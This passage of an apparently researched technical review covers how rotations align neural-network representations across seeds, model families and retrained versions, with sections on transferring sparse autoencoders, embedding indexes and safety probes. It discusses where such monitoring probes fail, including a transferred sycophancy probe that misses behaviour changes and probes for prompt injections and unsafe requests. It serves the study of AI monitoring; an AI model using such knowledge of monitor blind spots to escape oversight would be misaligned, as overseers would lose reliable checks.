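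| EV after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| EV of matched random noise | 0.94 to 0.98 | not reported | not reported |
| Correlation of feature activity without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | not reported | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature activity after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | not reported | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Without the rotation, the encoder projects the other network's activations onto the wrong directions. The decoder then sums directions largely unrelated to the input, and the reconstruction is often worse than predicting the mean. Applying one rotation per network pair and site recovers most of the lost EV. In the toy with shared weights, EV is within 0.025 of the autoencoder's EV on its own network.

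The repair shows that the strongest directions in two networks trained from different seeds respond to the same tokens. Fitting a rotation to unrelated paired activations would not have lined up these directions.

### Why a high score after rotation is weak evidence

McCann also gave the toy's autoencoder random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. These vectors don't come from any input, so they contain no features that two networks could share. They still scored between 0.94 and 0.98. The autoencoder has 512 directions for 64 coordinates, and it can apparently reconstruct almost any vectors with the right overall spread.

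In a post about the paper, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann uses this result to stress how badly the autoencoder performs on unrotated activations. The result also weakens the evidence from the rotated activations. They leave 1% to 2.4% of the variance unexplained, but the noise leaves 2% to 6%, so most of the recovery requires only that the two covariances align.

The scores for Pythia are hard to interpret without a noise baseline. If two directions hold 98% of the variance in Pythia-70m's middle layers, as in the transformers Gabriel and colleagues tested, a rotation could reach an EV of 0.98 by matching only those two directions out of 512.

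Comparing the activity of individual features is a stricter test. McCann ran the same autoencoder on both networks and correlated each feature's activity in one network with its activity in the other across tokens. On Pythia, the average correlation was close to zero without a rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with one, depending on the site. Even a correlation of 0.44 means a feature's activity in one network accounts for only about 19% of its variation in the other. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 ranged from 15% to 51% across sites.

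McCann concludes that the rotation explains most of the difference between seeds and leaves a small remainder. The correlations don't support calling the remainder small, but they may exaggerate it, because a slight error in the activations can push a sparse autoencoder's features across the threshold that switches them on or off. One could test this by adding random errors of the same size as the remainder to a network's own activations and measuring how far the correlation falls.

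Overfitting is a smaller concern. McCann fitted each rotation on a single batch and describes no separate test data, but the Pythia activations came from 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 vectors. If the two sets of vectors were unrelated and equally spread in all 512 dimensions, the best rotation for that many pairs would give an average cosine of about 0.08. Overfitting can therefore explain little of the match if McCann used all the tokens. It would matter much more with a batch of a thousand tokens. Neighbouring tokens are also not fully independent, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of vectors.

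### Whether the rotations are random

McCann also claims that the rotations between seeds are uniformly random, meaning that every orientation is equally likely. One piece of evidence is the distance of the fitted rotation from the identity matrix. In 512 dimensions, this distance is about 32.00 for a random rotation, and it averaged 31.99 across the 56 rotations for Pythia. In the toy experiment, it was 11.31 for a random rotation, 10.80 to 11.25 for independent networks, and 9.4 to 10.7 for networks with shared weights.

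The other evidence comes from the rotation's eigenvalues, which lie on a circle at angles that show how far the rotation turns different planes. McCann compared these angles with those of random rotations using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, and found no difference (p = 1.000).

That p-value is less impressive than it looks, because the test assumes independent values, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another and so spread out very evenly. Values spaced this evenly normally give a p-value near 1. For single rotations, McCann's test statistic was between 0.007 and 0.010, while 512 independent values would typically give about 0.04.

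Some orderly matrices would also pass both tests. One example is the matrix that shifts every coordinate one place along and moves the last one to the front. In 512 dimensions, its distance from the identity is exactly 32 and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced. McCann rules out simple reorderings of the coordinates by showing that the nearest one is about as far from the alignment matrix as it would be from a random rotation. But the same shift along a different set of axes would pass all three tests.

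Directions with little variance could also make a rotation look random, because all 512 directions count equally in these tests. If two directions hold nearly all the variance, the other 510 determine the result. If ten strong directions were the same in both seeds, the distance would fall to 31.69, well below the range of 31.94 to 32.03 that covers the middle 80% of the measurements. With only two, it would fall to 31.94, the bottom of that range. McCann describes the activations at Pythia's first site as nearly rank-deficient, so much of the fitted rotation there is arbitrary and would look random in any case.

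It would not be surprising if the rotation between two networks trained from different seeds looked random, since random starting weights usually favour no orientation. Unless the training algorithm favours certain axes, as Adam does to some extent, every relative orientation of the two networks is equally likely. This is also true of networks that have nothing in common, so a random-looking rotation is not evidence that two networks match.

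### Decoder directions and steering vectors

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed and paired the decoder directions by cosine similarity, without rotating anything. At intermediate layers, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

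The decoder directions are expressed in the same coordinates as the activations. If one seed's activations are a random rotation of the other's, the directions learned from them should be rotated too. The closest match to a given direction among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16.

The high cosines may come from the autoencoders. If both started from the same random directions and training on 65,536 tokens moved them only a little, their decoders would match regardless of what the networks had learned. Training one autoencoder on a model's activations and another on a randomly rotated copy of those activations would test this. If the decoders still matched, high cosines would not be evidence of shared features.

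The paper's abstract also states that the rotation transfers steering vectors, but McCann tested only unrotated vectors. He took three vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, from one Pythia seed and applied them unchanged to others. McCann calls the result "inverted" transfer because the vectors changed the output of the other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of the original. However, he measured the change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives its size but not its direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the vectors have the opposite effect in other seeds. In the post, McCann lists steering with rotated vectors among the predictions still to test.

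The toy networks also distribute computation differently across their components. McCann matched the networks' weights as closely as possible, allowing for rotations and other symmetries, then disabled each of ten components. The effects in one network correlated with those of disabling the corresponding components in another at only 0.52 to 0.69, below the threshold of 0.99 McCann had set in advance. So even if two networks produce nearly the same output and have similar activations after a rotation, a safety-relevant component found in one may not have an equally important counterpart in the other.

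### Differences that remain after the best rotation

Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, studied a case where a rotation should work especially well. They trained five small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until the networks reached neural collapse. At this late stage of training, all images of a digit have nearly the same representation, and the ten class averages lie at equal angles to one another. The averages therefore form roughly the same shape in every network.

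For each ordered pair of networks, Truong and Phan rotated the last hidden layer of one, the donor, onto that of the other, the recipient. They converted the donor's output weights in the same way and applied them to the recipient's representations of new images. A perfect match would have reproduced the donor's logits, but the resulting logits were off by 12% to 19%.

A shortage of anchors did not cause this error. When Truong and Phan randomised the part of the rotation that the anchors leave undetermined, the logits stayed the same. Drawing ten new samples of 1,000 anchors changed the error by only about 0.1% of its value. Averaged over recipients, the error was 14% for one donor network and 17% for another, so a developer who estimates the normal difference between seeds from a single pair could set the baseline too high or too low.

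Truong and Phan then tested whether the remaining differences identify the donor. They averaged the converted logits for each digit into a ten-by-ten table and compared it with tables made from other images. This identified the right donor for all 20 pairs, whereas guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The p-value is 0.0083, the lowest their test allows with five networks. During development they found that each test table had contributed to its own baseline, but correcting this did not change the result. Tables of accuracy per digit identified the donor no better than chance.

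The identification is easier than it may seem, because both tables for a pair use the same donor weights, recipient and fitted rotation, and differ only in the images. The test shows that the mismatch is stable across sets of images, but it can't show whether the mismatch comes from something the donor learned or from how the rotation happened to fit that pair.

For monitoring, the stability of the alignment error is the more important result. Two networks can solve the same task almost perfectly, with nothing wrong in either, and their representations can still differ consistently after the best rotation. A reproducible alignment error between retrained versions is therefore not a sign of an unintended change.

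### Rotations between language-model families

The evidence for larger models comes from Murphy and Brostow, who compared models from different families. This should be harder than comparing models that differ only in seed, since the architecture and training data also differ. They tested 56 ordered pairs drawn from 17 language models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the models in each pair were similar in size.

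Murphy and Brostow used words as anchors. The Jacobian lens, described earlier, gave them a vector for each word in the direction that promotes that word. They fitted a rotation from the vectors of 6,000 words in one model to the vectors of the same words in another. They then rotated the first model's vectors for 300 other words, none sharing a stem with the 6,000, and used the rotated vectors to steer the second model. For comparison, they also fitted a ridge map, which is a regularised linear map that isn't restricted to rotations.

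In the middle layers, the rotated vectors made the intended word the model's top choice in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the ridge map and 98.2% for the second model's own vector. In late layers, the rotation did at least as well as the ridge map in 49 of the 56 pairs.

Murphy and Brostow also looked at the side effects of steering. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, much more so than "carburetor". They ranked about 2,500 other words by how much their probability changed and correlated this ranking with the one produced by the second model's own vector.

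| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with adjusted variances | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | about 0 | about 0 |

The paper's main result is that a rotation recovers 92% of the steering of the best linear map. This figure is the ratio of these correlations, not of steering strengths, which were equal for the rotation and the ridge map in late layers. The adjusted version equalises the variances in the first model, rotates, and then applies the variances of the second. It almost closes the gap, so the two models seem to differ mainly in how strongly they use each direction, and hardly at all in the angles between directions.

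These vectors describe a layer's effect on the output, not the representation of an input. Murphy and Brostow also tried ordinary activations, averaged over texts ending in a given word. With these, the rotation reached 0.81, about 91% of the ridge map's 0.89.

Comparing a rotation only with a linear map can hide a poor match, because both may fail. Murphy and Brostow used vectors from language models to steer image classifiers that had never seen text. The rotation achieved 84% of the ridge map's effect, but only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vectors. In the language models, the rotated vectors promoted the target word about as much as the model's own vectors did, so the high ratio of the rotation's effect to the ridge map's does reflect successful steering there.

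Part of the agreement comes from the models' output weights. The CKA similarity of the word vectors was 0.78 in late layers, and it was still 0.57 when Murphy and Brostow replaced all the layers with untrained ones and kept only the trained output weights. The method also relies on single words, so a match for "dog" and "elephant" doesn't imply that two models handle a harmful request in the same way.

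### Depth, size and missing tests

In image classifiers, a rotation fits early layers best, and the fit gets worse with depth. Language models show no such simple pattern. In McCann's experiments, EV was highest in the middle of Pythia, and the correlation of feature activity was lowest just before the output. Between model families, Murphy and Brostow found that CKA rose from 0.50 in the first block to 0.78 in late layers, but rotated vectors reproduced side effects better in the middle. Gabriel and colleagues tried to find the same input in another model and had far more success at the final layer than in the middle. The error for one layer or measure is therefore a poor basis for judging what is normal for another.

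In Murphy and Brostow's comparison, larger models matched somewhat better, with CKA in late layers rising by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters but levelling off at about one billion. They measured CKA on models with up to 32 billion parameters and tested steering on models with up to about 13 billion.

The experiments on language-model seeds described here stop at 160 million parameters, and McCann names models above 10 billion parameters as the main untested case. Murphy and Brostow found that a rotation works between model families, so it would plausibly also work between two seeds of a 13-billion-parameter model. But Murphy and Brostow didn't transfer an autoencoder or measure how well individual inputs match. Training a large model twice for a comparison is expensive, which probably explains the lack of evidence.

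For retrained models, a rotation is accurate enough to transfer strong directions, such as those for common words, but not to expose subtle changes. Changing the seed alone left an error of 12% to 19% in the digit networks' logits and much weaker agreement between features in Pythia. Differences this large could easily hide a small drop in refusals. A fine-tuned copy should normally differ much less from its original, making an unintended change easier to see.

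## Keeping search indexes and probes working after a model is replaced

A company that replaces a model usually still has data and tools that depend on the old model's coordinates, such as stored vectors for millions of documents, classifiers trained on those vectors, and probes. It can recompute the vectors and retrain the classifiers, or try to rotate one model's vectors into the other's coordinates. It is easy to judge whether the rotation worked, because the search or the probe must still give useful results.

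### Recommenders retrained on a schedule

Recommendation services retrain their models often because tastes and catalogues change. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (Zielnicki and Hsiao, 2025), which draws on work at Netflix, describes how much recomputation this can require. Suppose an application collects vectors for 10 million users a day and trains on the last three months of them, about 900 million vectors. If the company retrains the recommender from scratch every day, it also has to recompute all 900 million vectors every day.

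Zielnicki and Hsiao's remedy has two steps. The first puts each version's vectors into a standard form by applying an SVD to the model's scores for every user-item pair. This step can stretch some coordinates and shrink others, so it also removes any such rescaling that a recommender's loss may allow. The second step rotates the result onto a reference version, using the items as anchors because Zielnicki and Hsiao expect them to change less than users. Both steps change user and item vectors in ways that cancel out, so every score stays the same.

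The comparison covered versions trained two and four weeks after the first one. Without alignment, the same user's vectors from the first two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.013. With alignment, the similarity was 0.82 after two weeks and 0.75 after four, while item vectors stayed at 0.82. For new user vectors combined with old item vectors, alignment raised the correlation with the original rankings from 0.035 to 0.62 after two weeks. At 0.62, mixing versions still reorders many recommendations. Some of the remaining difference must reflect changes in what people watched during the month, but without two training runs on the same data we can't tell how much is training noise.

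To avoid storing the first version forever, Zielnicki and Hsiao suggest aligning each version to the previous, already aligned one. They say this is exactly equivalent to aligning to the first version as long as the items stay the same. But in general, the two are equivalent only if the rotations fit perfectly, because otherwise errors can build up from version to version.

In practice the errors seem to grow slowly. In *Embedding stabilization for search re-ranking*, Kihara and Yuan used the method to align each day's vectors to the previous day's for LINE Part Time Jobs, a job-listing service. The similarity between versions was close to zero before alignment, and afterwards it was about 0.88 over a week and 0.87 over a month. Daily chaining also suits this service because most listings change at the start of each month, so a fixed reference would soon share few listings with the current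 version.

Kihara and Yuan then used the vectors as inputs to a model that orders search results, training it with vectors from one date and testing it with vectors from another. They measured nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant results appear near the top. Adding the vectors without alignment lowered the score for clicked listings from 0.490 to 0.478, while adding them with alignment raised it to 0.512.

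This is also the only one of these studies with results from a live service. In an A/B test, the new ordering raised revenue by 6.5% and the main performance measure for the whole service by 4.7%, but it did not significantly improve the measure for the search screen. The test also combined the aligned vectors with other measures for new listings, so it can't show how much the rotation contributed.

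Maystre and colleagues simulated monthly retraining with public film ratings to compare the rotation with other methods. They trained four versions, with only eight coordinates per vector, on six-month windows that each started a month after the last. Neighbouring versions therefore shared most of their data, which made the task easier than many real updates. For each of the 5,000 most-rated films, they used the film's vector from the new version to search the old version's vectors for the 100 most similar films. The rotation recovered more of the correct films than an unconstrained linear map did, and more than three methods that change the training to keep versions compatible.

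For classifiers that predict a film's genre, the rotation again beat the linear map, but this time all three training methods beat the rotation, including one that just starts each new version from the old vectors. All three also beat classifiers retrained on the new version's vectors, so they seem to have improved the vectors, perhaps by carrying over information from older ratings. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the linear map's poor results, since a map between eight-dimensional vectors has only 64 entries and the versions shared more than 8,000 films.

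### Searching an old index with a new model

A search engine stores one vector per document and compares it with the vector of each query. If the model is upgraded but the document vectors can't be recomputed, query vectors from the new model have to be compared with document vectors from the old one. Maystre and colleagues tested this with all 49 pairings of seven text-embedding models, with one model for the queries and one for the documents. They fitted each rotation, which aligns one model's vectors with another's, on 10,000 documents, because results barely improved beyond about that number. They then tested the rotations on three collections of roughly 160,000 to 230,000 documents.

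Searches across models failed almost completely without alignment but worked with a rotation. On two of the three collections, a stronger query model could improve the results considerably even though the documents kept their old vectors.

Maystre and colleagues found that an unconstrained linear map usually gave worse search results than a rotation when the new query model was stronger than the old one, even though the linear map fit the anchors more closely. A likely reason is that the linear map reproduces the old model's distances too closely. If the old model puts two unrelated documents close together, a linear map can move the new model's vectors closer together too, whereas a rotation preserves all the distances the stronger model has learned. When the new query model was weaker, the linear map sometimes did better, as expected if reproducing the old model's distances helps in that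 case.

Whether this makes a rotation worthwhile depends on what it is compared with. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) proposes three adapters, or maps that convert new queries for an old index: a rotation, a simplified linear map with a shift, and a small neural network. It reports results at 95% to 99% of what the new model would achieve with newly computed document vectors. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, object that a company already has a working system, so the adapter has to beat the old model.

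In a typical test of an upgrade, the old model found 83.35% of the relevant documents in its top ten results and the new model found 88.05%. The old model thus achieved 94.7% of the new model's result, compared with 46.8% for a rotation and 64% for the best of five kinds of adapter. Across the model pairs tested, adapters beat the old model only between two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, and by a negligible margin.

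These results are much less encouraging than those of Maystre and colleagues, whose largest gains came from replacing weak query models. Zhao and colleagues also searched about a million passages, so more wrong documents could displace the right ones from the top ten. They replayed fixed streams of queries and did not test a live service, but their objection doesn't depend on that. A company that still has access to the old model can keep using it for queries while it recomputes the document embeddings. A rotation makes more sense if a supplier has withdrawn the old model or the original documents are gone.

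Zhao and colleagues also point out that a company eventually has to recompute every document's vector if it wants to retire the old index. Until then, it can use the old index to find candidates and the new model to rank them, computing new vectors only for those candidates. In the same upgrade, this method came within 0.23 percentage points of the new model's result after 26.4% of the collection was recomputed.

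### Moving a probe to another model

A probe may not need a rotation to work on a successor that inherits the old model's weights, as with Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned copies. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model trained on outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one differed by 17 to 35 degrees between base model and successor, but the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words.

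The turn does little harm because a probe measures only the part of a representation along the probe's direction. After a 35-degree turn, 82% of the separation between the two classes still lies along the old direction (cos 35° = 0.82). However, a probe that transfers well can still be inaccurate. On another dataset, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

The position at which a probe reads the model's activations also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship and found that they transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read positions within the text itself. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, probes recovered authorship less well in the post-trained model than in the base model in four of six model families, even when they were trained on the post-trained model.

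Unrelated models are a harder case, which Alpman and Altun tested most thoroughly. They used two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, giving 30 ordered pairs of old and new models. They fitted each rotation on 600 neutral sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and needed no labelled examples for the new model. They took all representations from the last token of the prompt, at 60% of each model's depth.

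They compared two kinds of probe. A logistic probe adjusts its weights until they separate the training examples well. A "mean-shift" probe uses the difference between the two classes' average representations. The shift is between classes of prompt, not between model versions. The following table shows results for four tasks. The share kept is the amount by which the transferred probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5, divided by the same amount for a mean-shift probe trained on the new model. The AUROC figures are for the 12 pairs of Qwen and Gemma models.

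| Task | New model's own mean-shift probe | Transferred mean-shift probe | Transferred logistic probe | Share kept by mean-shift probe, 12 pairs | Share kept by mean-shift probe, other 18 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe or safe request (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard or easy mathematics problem (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
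| True or false statement (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

In the first three tasks, the label is a property of the prompt, and mean-shift probes lost very little. Logistic probes did worse on XSTest and MATH-500 because they rely more on directions in which the representations vary little. These directions match less well between models, and the probe's weights on them are unreliable. When Alpman and Altun trained probes on each half of the data separately, the two mean-shift directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to 0.97. For probes that corrected strongly for variation within each class, as logistic probes do in effect, the similarity was 0.08 to 0.18.

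A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the old alarm threshold still works. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms on harmless XSTest prompts, the transferred mean-shift probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the new model's own probe and 51% for the transferred logistic probe. When the threshold was set on harmless prompts from another dataset, the transferred probe's false alarm rate on XSTest was 31%. The rate for the new model's own probe was 27%, so the rotation was not the main cause of the false alarms.

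A rotated probe has simpler alternatives. If the label depends only on the prompt, a separate text classifier can predict it and is unaffected when the language model changes. But on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, two such classifiers scored 0.76, while a transferred probe scored 0.95. A developer can also train a new probe. A new probe matched the transferred mean-shift probe after training on at most 4 labelled prompts for XSTest, about 20 for hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 57 for MATH-500. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend retraining if the original labelled texts are still available, and transferring the probe if they have been deleted or can't be shared.

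### Better fit, worse transfer

Alpman and Altun also tried five more flexible maps on the same 30 pairs. All five fitted the neutral sentences better than a rotation did but transferred mean-shift probes worse. In the table, the fit is the average cosine similarity between mapped and actual vectors for sentences not used to fit the map, and the AUROC is averaged over the four tasks.

| Map | Fit, 600 anchors | AUROC, 600 anchors | Fit, 20,000 anchors | AUROC, 20,000 anchors | Cosine with new model's own probe, 20,000 anchors |
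|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.60 | 0.878 | 0.65 | 0.891 | 0.434 |
| Whitening, then rotation | 0.68 | 0.851 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Ridge map | 0.71 | 0.846 | 0.80 | 0.871 | 0.086 |
| Rotation plus neural network | 0.66 | 0.853 | 0.76 | 0.877 | 0.125 |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.812 | 0.79 | 0.852 | 0.065 |
| Kernel ridge map, a nonlinear version of ridge | 0.71 | 0.827 | 0.81 | 0.875 | 0.141 |

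The rotation was still ahead with 20,000 anchors, so a shortage of anchors can't explain its lead. The ridge map did worse because it shrank weaker directions that the probes use. The strongest quarter of the directions held 97.3% of the variance in the neutral sentences, so a map can fit those sentences well even if it reproduces the other directions poorly. But 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared length, and 40% of the MATH-500 probe's, lay outside that quarter. The ridge map kept about 88% of a vector's length along the strongest directions and only 12% along the weakest quarter, while a rotation keeps all of it.

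For example, the ridge map shrinks a probe's weights from 0.8 on a strong direction and 0.6 on a weak one to about 0.70 and 0.07. This turns the probe by 31 degrees, so it depends almost entirely on the strong direction. If the two classes differ mainly along the weak direction, the probe loses most of its ability to separate them. Whitening causes a different problem, because it amplifies the weak directions, which match worst between models.

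With 20,000 anchors, the ridge map's probes were nearly orthogonal to the new model's own probes (cosine 0.086), but their AUROC was only 0.02 below the rotation's, because many different directions can separate the same two classes. Even with a rotation, the cosine for MATH-500 was only about 0.13, yet the probe kept about 95% of its above-chance AUROC.

These results also help explain why Gabriel and colleagues found that linear maps worked better than rotations in the middle layers. Their task was to find the same input in another model, and a close fit along the strong directions probably helps with that, but a probe also depends on the weak directions.

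The comparison changes the map but keeps the models the same, so it doesn't show whether probes transfer less well between models with a larger alignment error. But it confirms that a low average error on neutral sentences gives little reassurance about a safety-relevant property that depends on a weak direction.

### The effect of anchors and of chaining

Six hundred anchor sentences were enough for the rotated probes to rank prompts well, even though the models have thousands of coordinates. In the experiment that varied the number of anchors, raising it to 20,000 increased the rotation's average AUROC only from 0.882 to 0.891. The average cosine between the rotated probes and the new model's own probes rose more, from 0.284 to 0.434, so recovering a direction accurately takes far more anchors than ranking prompts correctly.

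The content of the anchors sometimes mattered more than their number. Alpman and Altun replaced the SQuAD sentences with equal parts prose, program code, dialogue and text in ten non-English languages. This made almost no difference to the four main tasks, but it improved detection of prompt injections (texts that try to override a system's instructions) when the test examples came from a different dataset than the training examples. With 600 anchors, the mean-shift probe's AUROC rose from 0.781 to 0.887 and the logistic probe's from 0.835 to 0.944. Even 5,000 SQuAD sentences did worse than the 600 mixed ones. The test set had only 116 examples, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

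Dialogue alone also helped with prompt injections but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.028, so a mixture is safer. Unlabelled texts from the task itself worked even better on TruthfulQA, raising the score from 0.806 to 0.857. Some of that gain came from using the same question template for the anchors and the test.

Alpman and Altun then chained two rotations to move a probe through an intermediate model, fitting each rotation on its own 600 sentences. Over five tasks, the typical chain kept 95.7% to 99.9% of the above-chance AUROC that a direct rotation achieved, but the worst kept 47%. The stable results at LINE came from daily versions of a single model, so they don't show that chains between different models are safe. A developer who has several old models could instead rotate a probe from each one directly to the new model and average the results. On the three tasks with room for improvement,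 averaging closed 38% to 46% of the gap to the new model's own probe.

### When the label depends on the new model

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Alpman and Altun counted a response as sycophantic if the model changed its answer to match the user's stated opinion. Unlike a label for whether a request is harmful, this label depends on the model, since two models can respond differently to the same prompt.

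Transfer was much worse here. The new model's own logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for the transferred ones. For mean-shift probes, the AUROC was 0.78 and 0.71 respectively. Such a drop can have two causes. The rotation may convert the probe badly and lose its direction, or the probe may still predict the old model's behaviour, which the new model doesn't share.

Alpman and Altun scored each probe in three ways to separate disagreement between the models from loss of the probe's direction. They first applied the probe to the old model's representations and compared its outputs with the old model's behaviour. They then compared the same outputs with the new model's behaviour, so any drop in the score comes from disagreement between the models. Finally, they applied the rotated probe to the new model's representations, and any further drop comes from loss of the probe's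 direction. Averaged over all pairs, the first score equals that of the new model's own probe, because each model serves equally often as old and new.

| Prompts | Probe | Old model, old labels | Old model, new labels | New model, new labels | Loss from label disagreement | Loss from direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Mean-shift | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 31% | 69% |
| All | Logistic | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 64% | 36% |
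| Opinion contradicts both models | Mean-shift | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 98% | 2% |
| Opinion contradicts both models | Logistic | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 51% | 49% |

The last two rows are more informative, because a model can give way to the user only if the user's opinion differs from its own answer. On these prompts, nearly all of the mean-shift probe's drop came from differences in the models' behaviour, and almost none came from the rotation. The two models agreed on about 70% of the prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.26. The logistic probe lost about as much again through the rotation and ended up close to guessing.

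A better rotation can't fix label disagreement. The figures of 0.800 and 0.798 are especially discouraging for detecting a change of behaviour, because the rotated mean-shift probe, which measured the new model's internal state, predicted the new model's behaviour no better than the old model's internal state did. The probe had apparently carried over what the two models share and missed how the new one differs. If an update made a model more sycophantic, such a probe could give much the same readings as before.

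The evidence is limited to four models, 12 pairs and 32 claims, and the split for mean-shift probes on all prompts is very uncertain. The models came from two families, so their behaviour probably differed more than a model's differs from its fine-tuned copy's. But an unintended change of behaviour is by definition a disagreement between the old and new labels, so a developer has to observe the new model's behaviour on at least some prompts to find out whether a transferred probe still predicts it.

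### Detecting a property and changing it

A direction that detects a property well may not be the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They tested a series of directions ranging from a probe corrected for variation within each class to the difference of means, and compared their steering effects when they disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. In the main experiment, the best truthfulness probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

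They then carried directions between models with ridge maps fitted on neutral text. Such a map requires different conversions for steering vectors and probes. If the new model doubles a coordinate, a steering vector has to double along it too, but a probe's weight has to halve to give the same reading. With a rotation, both conversions are the same. When Sadeghi and Becker converted probes into Gemma as if they were steering vectors, the probes kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUROC.

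With the correct conversions, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC. Steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. But the two percentages measure different things, and losses are harder to see in AUROC when it is close to 1. On a scale that corrects for this, probes did better in nine cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

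They tested rotations only for probes, and the results partly agree with those of Alpman and Altun. A rotation was about as good as a ridge map or slightly better in 10 of the 12 cases. It was clearly worse for the two sentiment probes carried into Gemma, keeping 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for the ridge map.

The difference of means was also an unreliable probe in their Gemma model. Even without transfer, its AUROC was about 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. In Alpman and Altun's newer Gemma models, the same kind of probe reached 0.84 and 0.91 on TruthfulQA. The two studies used different model versions, layers and prompt formats, so it is unclear which difference matters. A developer should check that a mean-shift probe works on the old model before moving it to a new one.

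## What fine-tuning changes in a model's representations

Unlike networks trained from different seeds, a fine-tuned copy and a later checkpoint both start in their predecessor's coordinate system and may stay there, so they may not need a rotation to align them. Fitting one anyway can absorb part of the change that a developer wants to find. Whether to fit one depends on what kind of change the training produces.

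### Four parts of a change

Let X and Y contain the old and new representations of n anchors, with averages μ_X and μ_Y. X_c and Y_c are the centred matrices, and N is the sum of the singular values of X_cᵀY_c. The squared distance between the versions, ‖X − Y‖², is exactly the sum of four parts. The last column gives their values in the earlier four-anchor example, where the total was 26.

| Part | Formula | What happens to the anchors | Example |
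|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | n‖μ_Y − μ_X‖² | all move together | 0 |
| Rotation | 2(N − tr(X_cᵀY_c)) | all turn together about their average | 24 |
| Scale | (‖X_c‖ − ‖Y_c‖)² | all spread out or draw together | 0.70 |
| Shape | 2(‖X_c‖‖Y_c‖ − N) | they move relative to one another | 1.30 |

When the last three parts are added, the N terms and the ‖X_c‖‖Y_c‖ terms cancel, leaving ‖X_c‖² + ‖Y_c‖² − 2 tr(X_cᵀY_c), the squared distance between the centred matrices. None of the parts can be negative. The squared alignment error after centring is the sum of the scale and shape parts, so it leaves out the mean shift and the rotation.

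The first two parts can overlap in practice. If the average representation is far from the origin, a small rotation of all the representations about the origin moves the average a long way, and the formulas include that movement in the mean shift.

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) similarly splits the effect of a prompt on a model's representations. It first fits a mean shift, then adds in turn a rotation with a common scale factor, a separate scale factor for each axis, a general linear map and a nonlinear map. At each step it measures how much more of the change the map explains on held-out inputs. If the mean shift alone explained everything, adding one steering vector would reproduce the prompt's effect. None of the fine-tuning studies below reports such a split, so we have to infer the parts from other measurements.

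### Small movements after light fine-tuning

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fully fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned Google model, each on a different task. Three tasks had 2,000 training examples, and the fourth, calling software tools, had only 50. Chopra ran the same test texts through the original and each copy and compared the activations token by token. Chopra also compared the models using a sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features, trained on the original model. The table shows the average cosine similarity at an early and a late layer of the model's 26 layers.

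| Fine-tuning data | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

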